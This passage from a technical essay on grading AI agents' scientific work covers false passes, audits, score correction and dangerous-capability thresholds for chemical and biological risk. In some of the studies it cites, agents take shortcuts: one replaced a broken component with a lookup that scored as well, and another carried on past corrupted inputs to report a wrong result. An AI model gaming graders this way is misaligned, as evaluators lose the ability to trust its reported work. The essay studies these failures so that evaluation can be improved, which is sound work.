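One number can't separate sound from unsound work, so the grader needs more evidence, and the easiest kind to add is a second quantity. In the cholesterol task, all 11 faulty analyses named the right variant, and four of them also got the group's average right, so only the size of the effect showed that those four were faulty.

The mistake that accounted for half of the factory errors is a similar case. The agent had to model two machines with a shared operator who takes breaks. It stopped the machines during the break but not the operator, so the program recorded the break as working time. The number of parts produced and the queues were correct, but the operator was recorded as busy for 0.94 of the time instead of 0.88. A grader that checked only production would have passed all 15 models.

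In the illustration above, a tolerance of a factor of 1.5 passes 44% of unsound work. If the grader also required a second answer with the same spread of errors, and the two errors were independent, only 19% would pass, while the share of sound work that fails would rise from 0.7% to 1.4%. Errors in two quantities from the same workflow are rarely independent, however, and some faults affect only one of them. The task writer should therefore choose a second quantity that responds strongly to a likely fault. In the photon-counting task described earlier, asking for the number of pixels inside the circle would have exposed the wrong units.

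#### Conservation laws and other internal checks

Some checks don't need a reference. Matter and energy should balance, and parts that enter a factory should either leave it or still be inside. In a settled system, the average number of items must also equal their arrival rate multiplied by the average time they stay (Little's law).

Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira tested eight checks of this kind on the models from 243 attempts by agents running Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5.5. Of these models, 207 were valid and 30 contained a silent error, while the remaining six attempts ran out of their token allowance. The results show how little it means that a model runs:

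| Check | Silent errors caught (of 30) | Valid models flagged (of 207) | Planted defects caught (of 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model builds and runs | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Eight behavioural checks | 16 | 21 | 11 |
| Comparison with a reference model | 30, by definition | 0, by definition | 32 |

The researchers wrote the behavioural checks after seeing how the agents failed, so checks written without that knowledge would probably flag fewer than the 16 out of 30 flagged here. In one of the 16 cases, the model had the wrong time unit, but the check flagged it for an unrelated reason. None of the checks could detect that an agent had misread the task, because the resulting model is consistent but answers a different question.

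More than half of the 37 flagged models were valid, so automatically failing a run for any flag would create more false fails than it would prevent false passes. But the checks differ greatly in reliability. The check for an operator working while the machine is stopped caught all 15 cases without a false alarm. Most of the false alarms came from applying Little's law over too short a period. A task writer can first run each check on sound workflows to see which ones raise false alarms, then use the reliable checks to fail runs and the others only to select runs for an expert to read.

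Checks work better when they cover every stage. In *IRIS*, Manna, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) built a system that computes how a crystal's energy changes as its atoms move, with fixed tests after each step. The tests detected all 53 faults that the team planted, and 14 silent errors got through when the tests were switched off. The same team designed the system and the trial, so this is a favourable case.

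Their work also shows why one test is rarely enough. Every structure they generated for one material had the expected symmetry, but other tests found swapped atoms, wrongly scaled movements and a drift of the whole crystal, none of which changes the symmetry.

#### Changed inputs

A grader can also change the input and check whether the agent's answer changes accordingly. The single-cell study and *TwinLab-Bench* did this to detect answers recalled from memory, but it can also reveal faulty tool use. For example, the grader could detect the "com" mistake by running the agent's analysis on a small test file in which a single lithium ion moves a known distance. With the option on, LAMMPS would report zero displacement, so the analysis would fail under any reasonable tolerance, regardless of how many ions the real task has.

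In *BioAgent Bench*, Fa, Čuljak and colleagues (2026) damaged the input files of ten bioinformatics tasks to see whether an agent would notice. It noticed in seven but carried on in four of those, often by looking for replacement data or another analysis. In a cystic fibrosis task, the researchers scrambled the sample description so that it contradicted the instructions, and the agent completed the analysis and reported a wrong result. They also added a decoy file to each task. The agent used the decoy in two tasks, in one case because it loaded every file whose name ended a certain way.

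Each task was run only once per condition, and the models were from early 2026 or before, so these rates are weak evidence about current agents. Some of the files were so badly corrupted that programs couldn't read them, which tests only whether the agent copes with an obvious error. To test how an agent handles silent errors, a task needs a file that loads normally but contains values a specialist would find implausible.

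The writer must also decide in advance what counts as a good response. Stopping is safe, but an agent that reports the damage and obtains a clean copy has arguably done better. A grader that accepts only stopping would fail that agent.

#### A clean re-run

If the agent submits its scripts, the grader can rerun them. In *PaperBenchX*, the evaluator deletes all of the agent's results, restores only the submitted files in a fresh copy of the computing environment and runs them without internet access. Only the output of this second run counts, so the agent gets no credit for leftover results or claims in its report. Numbers that the agent typed into a results file would also be deleted, but a script could still print them, so the grader also looks for raw data and program logs.

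Clean replay doesn't catch a wrong setting, because rerunning the script repeats the mistake. In one *PaperBenchX* task, an agent running GPT-6 Astra had to model a light coupler on a chip. It got full marks for execution but only 42% for validation, which measures whether the results support the paper's claim. In another task, the agent's model of a smartphone antenna listed an important length among its parameters but never used it. Averaged over ten agents, the scores were 63% for building the model, 62% for running it and 43% for validation.

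A re-run can also fail sound work, for instance if the agent fixed a problem by hand and left the fix out of its script. Wu and colleagues reduce this risk by telling agents in advance exactly how the replay will work and by testing the replay on their own reference workflow first. Whether such a failure should count depends on the purpose of the score. Scientists need to be able to repeat a calculation, but an evaluator measuring what a model is capable of may care only that it worked once.

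### Grading the procedure

A task writer can grade the steps instead of adding checks on the results. The obvious way is to use a checklist, which works well for a narrow task. Grades from Park and colleagues' list of yes-or-no questions agreed with those of human experts, but the list didn't cover the nine scripts that used an unusual command. A fully automatic grader would probably have failed those scripts.

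A checklist brings back the bias against unconventional work because it lists the steps of the solution its author knows, and a sound workflow that takes another route misses some of them. For example, "The time step is 1 femtosecond" is a reasonable item for the lithium task, but an agent that held the bonds to hydrogen rigid, a standard technique, could safely use 2 femtoseconds and would lose the mark. Stronger agents are likely to lose marks this way more often because they know more methods.

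*Beyond Execution* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the stricter graders, which checks attempts to reproduce machine-learning papers. It requires certain named components in the agent's code and compares the code's structure with that of a reference program. If the similarity is too low, the attempt fails regardless of its results.

This rule makes sense in their setting, where they found shortcuts or unfinished work in 17 of 30 runs. In one, the text-generation component didn't work, so the agent replaced it with a simple lookup that scored just as well. Replacing a method is a failure when the task is to reproduce it, but on an open question the same rule would reject any valid alternative with a different structure. Even in their own tests, some correct values triggered an error because the agent had stored them under unexpected names.

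A looser procedure score has the opposite weakness. Geneticists can choose among several accepted programs to find mutations in a genome, each with its own number of steps. To allow for such differences, Fa and colleagues had an AI model estimate how many steps a task needed and how many the agent had completed, and told it to weight completion more heavily than numerical accuracy. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 100% of the steps. But when they ran a GPT-5.2 agent four times per task, the categories it reported, such as lists of genes, overlapped by only 43% on average between runs. Some of that variation may reflect legitimate choices, but a completion score can't show how much.

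#### Asking for evidence

A better approach is to ask what would convince a specialist that the work is valid, and to accept any method that supplies it. For the lithium task, a writer could replace the prescribed steps like this:

| Prescribed step | Evidence that any sound method can supply |
|---|---|
| The time step is 1 femtosecond | Halving the time step doesn't change the coefficient beyond the noise |
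| The main run lasts 1.1 nanoseconds | The first and second halves of the run give compatible coefficients |
| The "com" option is off | The analysis gives the right distance for a single moving ion |

*PaperBenchX* does some of this. For each task, an expert records acceptable alternative methods and the evidence the claim needs. An agent that says its calculation converged must supply the convergence record, and one that reports a value must supply the raw output and the analysis that produced it. The grader accepts different file layouts and units if the agent documents them. Fixed scripts check whatever they can, and an AI model judges the rest against the expert's criteria. The expert's list of alternatives can still be incomplete, so a submission that uses an unlisted method should go to a human reviewer before the grader fails it.

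How the criteria are combined also matters. A *PaperBenchX* task has a median of 38 criteria, and a run counts as a full reproduction if its weighted score exceeds 90%. With equal weights, a run could miss three of the 38 and still count. A missed criterion may be trivial, or it may cover a setting that invalidates the result if it is wrong. A fatal error will often make a run fail several criteria, but task writers shouldn't rely on this. It is safer to require every criterion that no sound workflow can fail and use the rest to describe partial progress.

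Asking for evidence also tells the agent what to check. An agent that would never have tested its time step may do so when the instructions require it, and its score is then a weaker measure of how it would work for a scientist who didn't think to ask. The grader can avoid this by running the tests itself on the submitted files. If that would take too long, it can ask for the evidence only after the agent has committed to an answer.

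## Auditing a sample of runs and correcting the score

Even a carefully designed grader makes some errors, but an evaluator who knows its error rate can estimate the true success rate from the measured one.

### How one grader inflates weak agents and deflates strong ones

The measured rate, as given earlier, adds the passes from sound work to those from unsound work:

p = (1 − β)θ + α(1 − θ)

Subtracting θ gives the bias:

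p − θ = α(1 − θ) − βθ

The first term is the inflation from false passes, which is largest for weak agents because more of their work is unsound and can be wrongly passed. The second term is the deflation from false fails, which is largest for strong agents. The two cancel when θ = α/(α + β). The grader inflates the score when θ is below that value and deflates it when θ is above.

With α = 0.10 and β = 0.15, the crossover is at 0.40:

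| True rate θ | Passes from sound work | Passes from unsound work | Measured rate p | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.085 | 0.090 | 0.175 | +0.075 |
| 0.40 | 0.340 | 0.060 | 0.400 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.680 | 0.020 | 0.700 | −0.100 |

Even for the middle agent, 15% of the passes come from unsound work.

The measured score rises linearly with the true score, with slope 1 − α − β, here 0.75, so any real difference between two agents shrinks by a quarter. An agent that never does sound work scores 0.10, and a perfect one scores 0.85. If α and β are the same for every agent, the ranking is still correct, but progress from one model to the next looks slower than it is.

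The crossover depends on the tolerance. In the earlier illustration, a 10% tolerance gave α = 0.11 and β = 0.53. This puts the crossover at 0.17, so the grader deflates most agents' scores. A tolerance of a factor of 1.5 gave α = 0.44 and β = 0.01, and that grader inflates the score of every agent with a true rate below 0.98. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) derives the same relation for AI models that grade other models' answers, and gives an example with α = 0.30, β = 0.10 and a crossover at 0.75.

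### Three graders on the same answers

β can be far larger than 0.15 even when the grader only has to find a number in the agent's output. Zheng and Hsu (2026), in *Grading the Grader*, gave 153 numerical questions to LAMBDA, a data-analysis system made of several AI agents. LAMBDA's replies mix code, tables and comments, so a grader has to work out which number is the answer.

Zheng and Hsu compared two strict graders and a lenient one. The strict graders are fixed programs that extract numbers from the text and accept an answer within 2% of the reference. One takes the last number it finds, and the other searches the passage that shares the most words with the question. The lenient grader also uses GPT-4o-mini to check the whole output of each answer that failed, allowing a 3% difference. A human then read every full record and found that 72 of the 153 answers agreed with the reference.

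| Grader | Matching answers passed (of 72) | Other answers passed (of 81) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, last number | 19 | 0 | 12% |
| Strict, best passage | 62 | 0 | 41% |
| Lenient | 70 | 0 | 46% |
| Human reader | 72 | 0 | 47% |

In one task, the agent correctly printed a probability of 0.61 and then displayed the first rows of its data table. The better strict grader picked out the number 2, which came from an instruction in the code to round to two decimal places.

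These scores also depend on a follow-up message that asked the agent to state a single number when its answer was missing or unclear. The researchers needed it in 98 tasks. The lenient grader passed only 25 of the 72 based on the output from before any follow-up.

None of the graders passed any of the 81 other answers, so the 95% upper limit on that error rate is about 3.6%. The human labels record whether the number agreed with the reference, not whether the workflow was sound, so this is not an estimate of α. Some of the 81 may have been defensible analyses that made a different choice from the reference. One person assigned the labels and could see the automatic grades during the first stage of checking. The study is good evidence on how well graders read answers, but experts would need to examine the workflows to measure α and β.

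### How to run the audit

The earlier advice on fair regrading also applies to an audit. In order, the steps are:

1. Write the criteria for soundness and try them on a few runs that won't count. Dong and colleagues set aside eight runs for this.
2. Draw one random sample from the passes and another from the fails, and record the random seed so that others can repeat the draw.
3. Shuffle the two samples together and remove the grade, the reference answer and the model's name.
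4. Give each workflow to two experts who work separately. Each expert marks it sound, unsound or impossible to judge, and names the fault if there is one.
5. Count how often the experts agreed, and only then settle the disagreements.
6. Reattach the grades and calculate the sound share of the passes and of the fails separately.

Hiding the reference answer matters because a reviewer who knows that an answer is right may look less carefully for faults. The AI judge in the earlier study of mathematical reasoning had this kind of bias.

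The experts also need the complete record. Zheng and Hsu's reader first judged each answer from excerpts of at most 100 characters, and these verdicts matched the final ones in 136 of 153 cases. But the task there was to find a number, and an excerpt that short would rarely include the input option that spoiled a simulation. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots from their 150 records, their two AI raters changed 12 and 13 of their verdicts. One rater then found 8 false fails instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10.

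Some benchmarks check only positive scores. *OmniStepBench* (2026) sends suspicious ones to a second AI judge, which can either keep the score or set it to zero. This removes credit for empty or unfinished work but can never raise a score.

### A worked example

Let s₁ be the sound share of the audited passes and s₀ the sound share of the audited fails. Passes make up a share p of all runs, so the estimate of the true rate is

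θ = p × s₁ + (1 − p) × s₀

Suppose an agent passes 140 of 200 runs, so p = 0.70. Experts audit 40 of the passes and find 39 sound, and audit 40 of the fails and find 16 sound. The corrected estimate is 0.70 × 0.975 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.8025, or about 0.80.

Pooling the audited runs, a common mistake, would give the fails too much weight, because the experts read two thirds of the fails but less than a third of the passes. The pooled score would be 0.69 (55 sound runs out of 80). Auditing only one group would also mislead, since correcting only the passes would lower the score to 0.68 and correcting only the fails would raise it to 0.82.

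The variance of the estimate has three parts, where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of audited passes and fails and N is the number of runs:

| Source of uncertainty | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Only some passes audited | p² s₁(1 − s₁)/n₁ | 0.00030 |
| Only some fails audited | (1 − p)² s₀(1 − s₀)/n₀ | 0.00054 |
| Only 200 runs made | (s₁ − s₀)² p(1 − p)/N | 0.00035 |

They add up to 0.00119. The square root, 0.034, is the standard error, and a margin of 1.96 standard errors around the corrected rate gives a 95% interval of about 0.735 to 0.870. The measured rate of 0.70 is below this interval.

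The fails contribute most of the uncertainty because the experts found them so mixed. Even so, the best split of 80 audits, 34 passes and 46 fails, would reduce the variance by less than 2% compared with an equal split. An equal split is therefore a sensible default when nobody knows s₁ and s₀ in advance.

The automatic grades are wrong fairly often, but using them still narrows the margin of error. If the experts had read 80 runs drawn at random and ignored the grades, the margin would have been about ±0.087 instead of ±0.067, and they would have needed about 134 audits to match the smaller margin. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies estimators built on these same two shares and shows that, for large samples, such an estimator can reach the smallest variance this kind of data allows.

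The interval rests on several simplifications:

- It uses a normal approximation, which is poor when the experts find only one unsound pass in 40. An exact calculation allows the unsound share of passes to be as high as 13%, and that alone would bring the estimate down to 0.73.
- It treats the 200 runs as independent. If they are really 40 tasks with five attempts each, attempts at the same task will tend to succeed or fail together and the interval will be too narrow. The evaluator can instead resample whole tasks many times and see how much the estimate varies.
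- It describes how the agent would do on many more runs of the same kind. For a statement about these 200 runs only, the third term disappears and the first two shrink, giving roughly 0.76 to 0.84.
- It assumes that the experts are right.

The audit also gives the grader's error rates. Scaled up to all 200 runs, it implies about 160 sound workflows, of which 24 failed, and about 40 unsound ones, of which three or four passed. So β is about 0.15 and α is about 0.09. The scaling is needed because the raw audit counts would give α = 1/25 = 0.04 and β = 16/55 = 0.29, and correcting the score with those rates would give 0.99.

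### Correcting a score with known error rates

An evaluator who already knows α and β can correct a score without a new audit. Solving the first formula for θ gives

θ = (p − α)/(1 − α − β)

The numerator subtracts the score that an agent with no sound work would get, and dividing by the denominator restores the compressed scale to its full range. With α = 0.10 and β = 0.15, a measured 0.70 becomes 0.60/0.75 = 0.80.

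This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. A sound workflow corresponds to an infected person, and a pass to a positive test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In a separate validation study, the test had missed 13 of 221 infected people and wrongly flagged one of 32 uninfected people. Correcting for these errors lowers the estimate to 2.4%.

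The standard error is 3.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with a prevalence anywhere from zero to almost 10%. About four fifths of the variance comes from the 32 uninfected people in the validation study. If the test had wrongly flagged two of them instead of one, the corrected prevalence would have been −1%. An evaluator faces the same difficulty with a weak agent, because most of its passes may be false and the corrected score depends almost entirely on α.

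Epidemiologists still use the method. *From case counts to probability sampling* applies it to simulated PCR results in a study of pandemic surveillance. Lee and colleagues applied it to AI graders and tested it on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. They took the human votes as the truth and had GPT-4.1-mini judge the same pairs. They estimated the judge's error rates from a random tenth of the votes and corrected its verdicts on the rest. Over 100 repetitions, the correction reduced the bias for all six models. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

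With intervals that wide, the evaluator might do better to use the expert labels alone. Lee and colleagues work out when the Rogan–Gladen correction gives a smaller variance than those labels, assuming an unlimited number of graded runs. If α and β are equal, both have to be below about 0.15, even in the most favourable case, where half of the work is sound. None of the seven AI judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met this condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark. Chen and colleagues prove that estimating a grader's average error from the agent's own labelled runs, and correcting for it, gives a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen. The weighted audit is therefore the better method for an agent whose runs the experts can read.

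Rogan–Gladen is useful when the error rates come from elsewhere, because α and β can stay the same while the true rate changes. The shares s₁ and s₀ can't. Epidemiologists call s₁ the positive predictive value, and *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives its formula, which in the notation used here is

s₁ = (1 − β)θ/p

With the same grader, s₁ is 0.97 and s₀ is 0.40 for the strong agent in the first table, but 0.49 and 0.02 for the weak agent. Applying the strong agent's shares to the weak agent's score of 0.175 would give an estimated true rate of 0.50. Rogan–Gladen would give the correct rate, 0.10.

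### When the correction becomes unstable

The denominator, 1 − α − β, measures how well the grader separates sound from unsound work. If α + β = 1, the grader passes sound and unsound workflows equally often, so p equals α whatever the agent does, and the score contains no information about θ. Near that point, the correction magnifies small errors. With α + β = 0.9, for example, each percentage point of chance variation in the score becomes ten points in the corrected estimate.

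A wide tolerance can make the corrected score imprecise because it lets much of the unsound work pass. In the earlier illustration, a tolerance of a factor of two passed 68% of unsound work (α = 0.68) and failed almost no sound work. If half of an agent's workflows are sound, its measured score is 0.84 and its corrected score is 0.50. But with 200 runs, the 95% margin on the corrected score is about ±0.16, even if α is known exactly. If the evaluator believes α is 0.72 instead of 0.68, the corrected score drops to 0.43.

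The formula can also give impossible results. If p is below α, the estimate is negative, and if p is above 1 − β, it exceeds 1. This may be due to chance in a small sample, or the error rates may be wrong for this agent. Setting a negative estimate to zero would hide that possible problem.

When experts can label only a few runs, estimates of the error rates are noisy. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the true rate and both error rates together, while restricting the error rates to ranges that are plausible given the expert labels. This adds a little bias but reduces variance. In the paper's tests, it reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods. This gain is modest, and auditing more runs would help more where the budget allows.

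### Error rates from another model

Reusing error rates is valid only if they apply to the new agent, and there are good reasons to expect they often won't. For medical tests, *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* states that the accuracy estimates must be unbiased for the given application.

For scientific software, α depends on the agent's mistakes as well as on the grader. In the earlier calculations, a 20% tolerance passed 21% of wrong answers when they were widely scattered and 64% when they lay close to the reference. Suppose an evaluator measures α = 0.21 on a weak agent with scattered errors, then tests a better agent whose errors lie close to the reference, so that α is now 0.64. If half of the new agent's work is sound and the grader never fails sound work, the agent scores 0.82. Correcting that score with the old α gives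 0.77, but the true value is 0.50. β can change too, because some grading faults appear only once agents are capable enough to reach them.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly score correction can go wrong. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice biology questions. An AI judge, Mistral Large, read their reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the right option. Fiedler then corrected both models' scores using error rates measured only on Qwen, as an evaluator might do to save on labelling.

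| | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 77% | 72% | +5 |
| Judge's raw score | 70% | 83% | −13 |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates | 24% | 58% | −33 |
| Corrected with each model's own rates | 58% | 58% | 0 (interval −64 to +53) |

The raw scores put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction made the error worse. The corrected 95% interval, −49 to −19 points, was far from the true difference. The judge rejected 25% of Gemma's correct answers but only 1% of Qwen's. It also accepted 65% of Gemma's wrong answers, so α + β for Gemma was about 0.91. This is why correcting with Gemma's own error rates didn't fix the comparison.

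Fiedler recommends measuring the error rates separately for each model and comparing the values of 1 − α − β before using the same correction for all of them. Even if this check finds no clear difference, a shared correction can be misleading. On mathematics questions, the difference between the two models' values was within the margin of error, but the shared correction put Gemma behind by 9 points when the models were practically tied.

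These are old models and an unusually poor judge, so the size of the failure isn't typical. Much stronger coding agents show a milder version. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) examined the official top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, and found that strengthened tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's previously passing repairs. The rate ranged from 10.8% to 23.2% across agents, a wider spread than chance would explain. Neighbouring agents near the top typically differ by only 0.2 to 0.4 points, so subtracting the same error rate from every score couldn't rank them reliably.

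The safest course is to audit a sample of runs from every model whose score matters. If that isn't possible, the evaluator can apply the correction over a range of plausible error rates. For a measured score of 0.70, with α between 0.05 and 0.20 and β between 0.10 and 0.20, the corrected rate lies between 0.71 and 0.87. For a measured score of 0.12, it lies between 0 and 0.09, and any α above 0.12 is incompatible with the score unless chance has lowered the score. Edwards and colleagues advise leaving out incompatible combinations of α and β.

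### Runs that nobody can judge

Experts will be unable to judge some runs, usually because a file or log is missing. Leaving these runs out assumes they resemble the others, which is doubtful because long, disorderly runs are more likely to have missing records.

It is more honest to calculate the result twice, counting every undecided run first as unsound and then as sound. *AGENTEVAL* (Gao, 2026) demonstrates this on 192 runs in which agents handled retail returns. With full records, 187 returns met the requirements. Gao then withheld the evidence for 96 runs. The remaining records established 92 successes, so the success rate had to lie between 92/192 and 188/192, or 47.9% and 97.9%. The true rate, 97.4%, is near the top of that range.

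These bounds account for the missing verdicts but not for sampling variation, so they are not a confidence interval. They also assume that each undecided run is either sound or unsound and that the other verdicts are correct. Gao describes tasks that violate the first assumption, in which the agent asked the requester a necessary question and never got a reply. An ambiguous question in a scientific benchmark can have the same effect, and the evaluator should then fix the question instead of calculating bounds.

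The evaluator can include both kinds of uncertainty by calculating the bounds first and then extending each end by its own sampling margin. Suppose the experts in the worked example had found 37 passes sound and one unsound, with two undecided, and 14 fails sound and 22 unsound, with four undecided. Counting the undecided runs as unsound gives 0.75, and counting them as sound gives 0.82. With the sampling margins, the range is about 0.67 to 0.88, which is half as wide again as the original interval because six of the 80 runs were undecided.

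Dong and colleagues could not classify five of the 150 fails in their audit because evidence was missing. Those five could raise the share of wrong verdicts by at most 3.3 percentage points, which is less than the sampling error.

### When experts disagree

Raters can disagree widely about whether a verdict is sound. Dong and colleagues had two AI raters and two groups of people judge the same 104 fail verdicts. The human groups judged 13.5% and 20.2% of them to be wrong, and the AI raters 13.5% and 7.7%. The two human groups agreed on the classification in 86% of cases. The set deliberately included every run on which the AI raters had disagreed, so ordinary runs should be easier to judge. Still, an audit by a single rater could have reported less than half the error rate that another would have found.

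AI raters could make audits much cheaper, but in this study each one agreed with the human groups only 76% to 82% of the time, which is not far above chance when most verdicts are the same. Evaluators should check AI raters against experts on runs from the same benchmark before using them.

Some disagreements are about facts. When one expert noticed that the "com" option was on and the other missed it, showing both of them the input file will settle it. A majority vote would be a mistake here, because two reviewers who overlooked a fatal setting would outvote the one who found it.

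Some disagreements between experts are about standards, such as whether a straight-line fit just below the required quality is good enough. It helps to ask the objecting expert whether a competent colleague could reasonably accept the work. If the answer is yes, the workflow counts as sound. If the experts still can't agree, a third specialist can decide.

If the experts still disagree, the evaluator can report two estimates: a strict one that counts a workflow as sound only if both experts accept it, and a lenient one that requires only one to accept it. Suppose the experts in the worked example agree on all 40 passes. Among the 40 fails, both call 13 sound and 21 unsound, and they disagree on six. The strict estimate is 0.78 and the lenient one is 0.825. This gap is smaller than the sampling error, so auditing more runs would help more here than resolving the six disagreements.

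Experts can agree and still be wrong, and with silent errors they are more likely to miss a fault than to invent one. If both overlook the fatal setting in a fifth of unsound workflows, an agent with a true rate of 0.75 will appear to have a rate of 0.80. Planting faults in some of the known-verdict runs suggested earlier for checking reviewers can show how often this happens.

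## Comparing the score with a danger threshold

A danger threshold is a level of capability at which a developer or government has said that a model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic defines its thresholds for biology and chemistry in words, not numbers, so an evaluator can't compare the corrected score with them directly. Anthropic decides whether a model meets them using a mixture of scores, expert opinion and experiments.

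### Anthropic's two thresholds

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, and another for new ones, CB-2. A model meets CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. It meets CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon.

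According to footnotes to CB-2, the team has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, the rare experts number perhaps in the hundreds, and "otherwise" refers to a world with only the AI models of 2023. The fixed date matters because if Anthropic compared each new model with the one before, a long series of small improvements might never count as crossing the threshold.

Anthropic reworded CB-2 in May 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the report on tests and safeguards published with the model, shows the old and new definitions side by side. Anthropic calls the change a clarification and expects earlier conclusions to hold. But the new wording makes CB-2 easier to meet in one way and harder in another. It requires damage comparable to that of COVID-19 or worse, where the old definition required damage far beyond it. It also requires the model to replace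 an expert, where before the model only had to help significantly.

Neither threshold includes a success rate. Anthropic warns that developers may have very different views of what counts as good risk assessment, so its definitions don't show how another company would respond to the same score.

### From fixed tests to an overall judgement

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, relied on tests specified in advance. The company dropped them in October 2024 because they could miss new risks or be stricter than the real threshold. An intermediate version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model if its capabilities were far enough below the threshold or the required safeguards were in place. Under such a rule, a company that is unsure about a model's capabilities applies stronger safeguards. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for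 Claude Opus 4, the company could not rule out that the model gave dangerous help, so it released the model with the stronger safeguards.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Section 2*, which summarizes the tests on Claude Mythos Preview, the first model assessed under the new rules, describes a shift in emphasis from ruling thresholds in or out toward judging the overall level of risk. In the July version, Anthropic writes that it can't specify in much detail beforehand which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Instead, it asks developers for a strong argument that their models won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. Every three to six months, it also publishes a risk report that weighs capabilities and safeguards together.

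So Anthropic has largely moved from pass-or-fail tests to an overall assessment, but it has kept the thresholds and still states whether each new model crosses CB-2. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews these documents, argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises people had relied on. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), he agrees that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, doesn't cross CB-2, but complains that nobody knows what higher number would have triggered the threshold.

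The complaint is fair, since a company that never says what result would change its mind can explain away any result. But a fixed cutoff would help less than it seems if nobody has measured the grader's error rates. A developer's cutoff would be more useful if it were announced together with the audit that will correct the score.

### How much the automated scores count

Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 combines automated tests with expert ratings and a team exercise. The experts rated the model's uplift, or how much it improves a person's chance of completing a harmful project compared with the tools they already have. On two long virology tasks, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. From these and other results, the company concluded only that the model may meet CB-1, which it already assumed as a precaution.

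The human evidence counted for more in the decision on CB-2. Anthropic decided, "with some uncertainty", that the model falls short of this threshold because it has few original ideas, shows poor strategic judgement and makes mistakes that only an expert would catch. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, urges Anthropic to run larger human evaluations and develop new tests for CB-2.

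Anthropic ran only automated biology tests on Claude Opus 5, released in July, because it didn't expect the model to be more capable than its strongest one, Claude Mythos 5. The Opus 5 *System Card* (2026) reports a score of 0.802 on one of the virology tasks, which is 0.002 above the notable level. That margin is far too small to mean anything if the grader makes errors.

Opus 5 matched or slightly beat Mythos 5 across the automated tests, but Anthropic still judged it the less capable model. Part of the evidence was a harmless task in which the agent had 24 hours to design 30 proteins that would bind one muscle-regulating protein but not a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 in its one run, while an early version of Opus 5 failed to finish in either of its two runs. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 sometimes spent hours debugging its own checks, which is a believable reason for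 doing worse on long projects than on short tests. But three runs are weak evidence for overriding the test scores, especially when the lower rating calls for fewer safeguards.

Anthropic says the automated grader in one of its dangerous-capability tests, on DNA design, may reject some valid approaches and pass some designs that wouldn't work. Without the rates of these false fails and false passes, nobody can tell whether the score is too high or too low. Anthropic plans to retire the test.

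### Ruling a model out and ruling it in

Suppose a developer decides that a model needs stronger safeguards if an agent running on it does sound work in 75% of attempts at a set of tasks. The developer can claim that the model is below this threshold only if the upper bound on the true rate θ is lower than 0.75, and that it is above the threshold only if the lower bound is higher than 0.75. If the interval for θ includes 0.75, the evidence supports neither claim.

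The agent in the audit example passed 70% of its 200 runs, which suggests that it is below the threshold. The corrected estimate was about 0.80, with an interval of 0.735 to 0.870, so the developer can't conclude that the model is safe. It can't quite conclude that the model is over the threshold either. The table shows how the conclusion depends on the evidence, assuming that larger samples give the same proportions:

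| Evidence | 95% interval | Conclusion about the 0.75 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 200 runs, no audit | 0.64 to 0.76 | Undecided, apparently close to safe |
| 2,000 runs, no audit | 0.68 to 0.72 | Apparently below |
| 200 runs, 80 audited | 0.735 to 0.870 | Undecided, probably above |
| 400 runs, 160 audited | 0.755 to 0.850 | Above |

The second row is the dangerous one because ten times as many runs narrow the interval without correcting the grader's bias, leaving the developer confident in a precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Reading more of the existing runs wouldn't settle the question either. If the experts read all 200 and found the same proportions, the interval would still start at 0.747, and the developer would also need new runs.

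The claim also determines which runs the experts should read first. To show that a model is below the threshold, an evaluator can count every pass as sound and audit only the fails. This can only overstate θ, so the claim holds if the upper bound is still below 0.75. To show that a model is above the threshold, the evaluator can count every fail as unsound and audit only the passes. In the example, these methods give the earlier one-sided figures of 0.82 and 0.68. With a sampling margin added, the figures are valid bounds, and auditing only one group of runs saves expert time when θ isn't close to the threshold.

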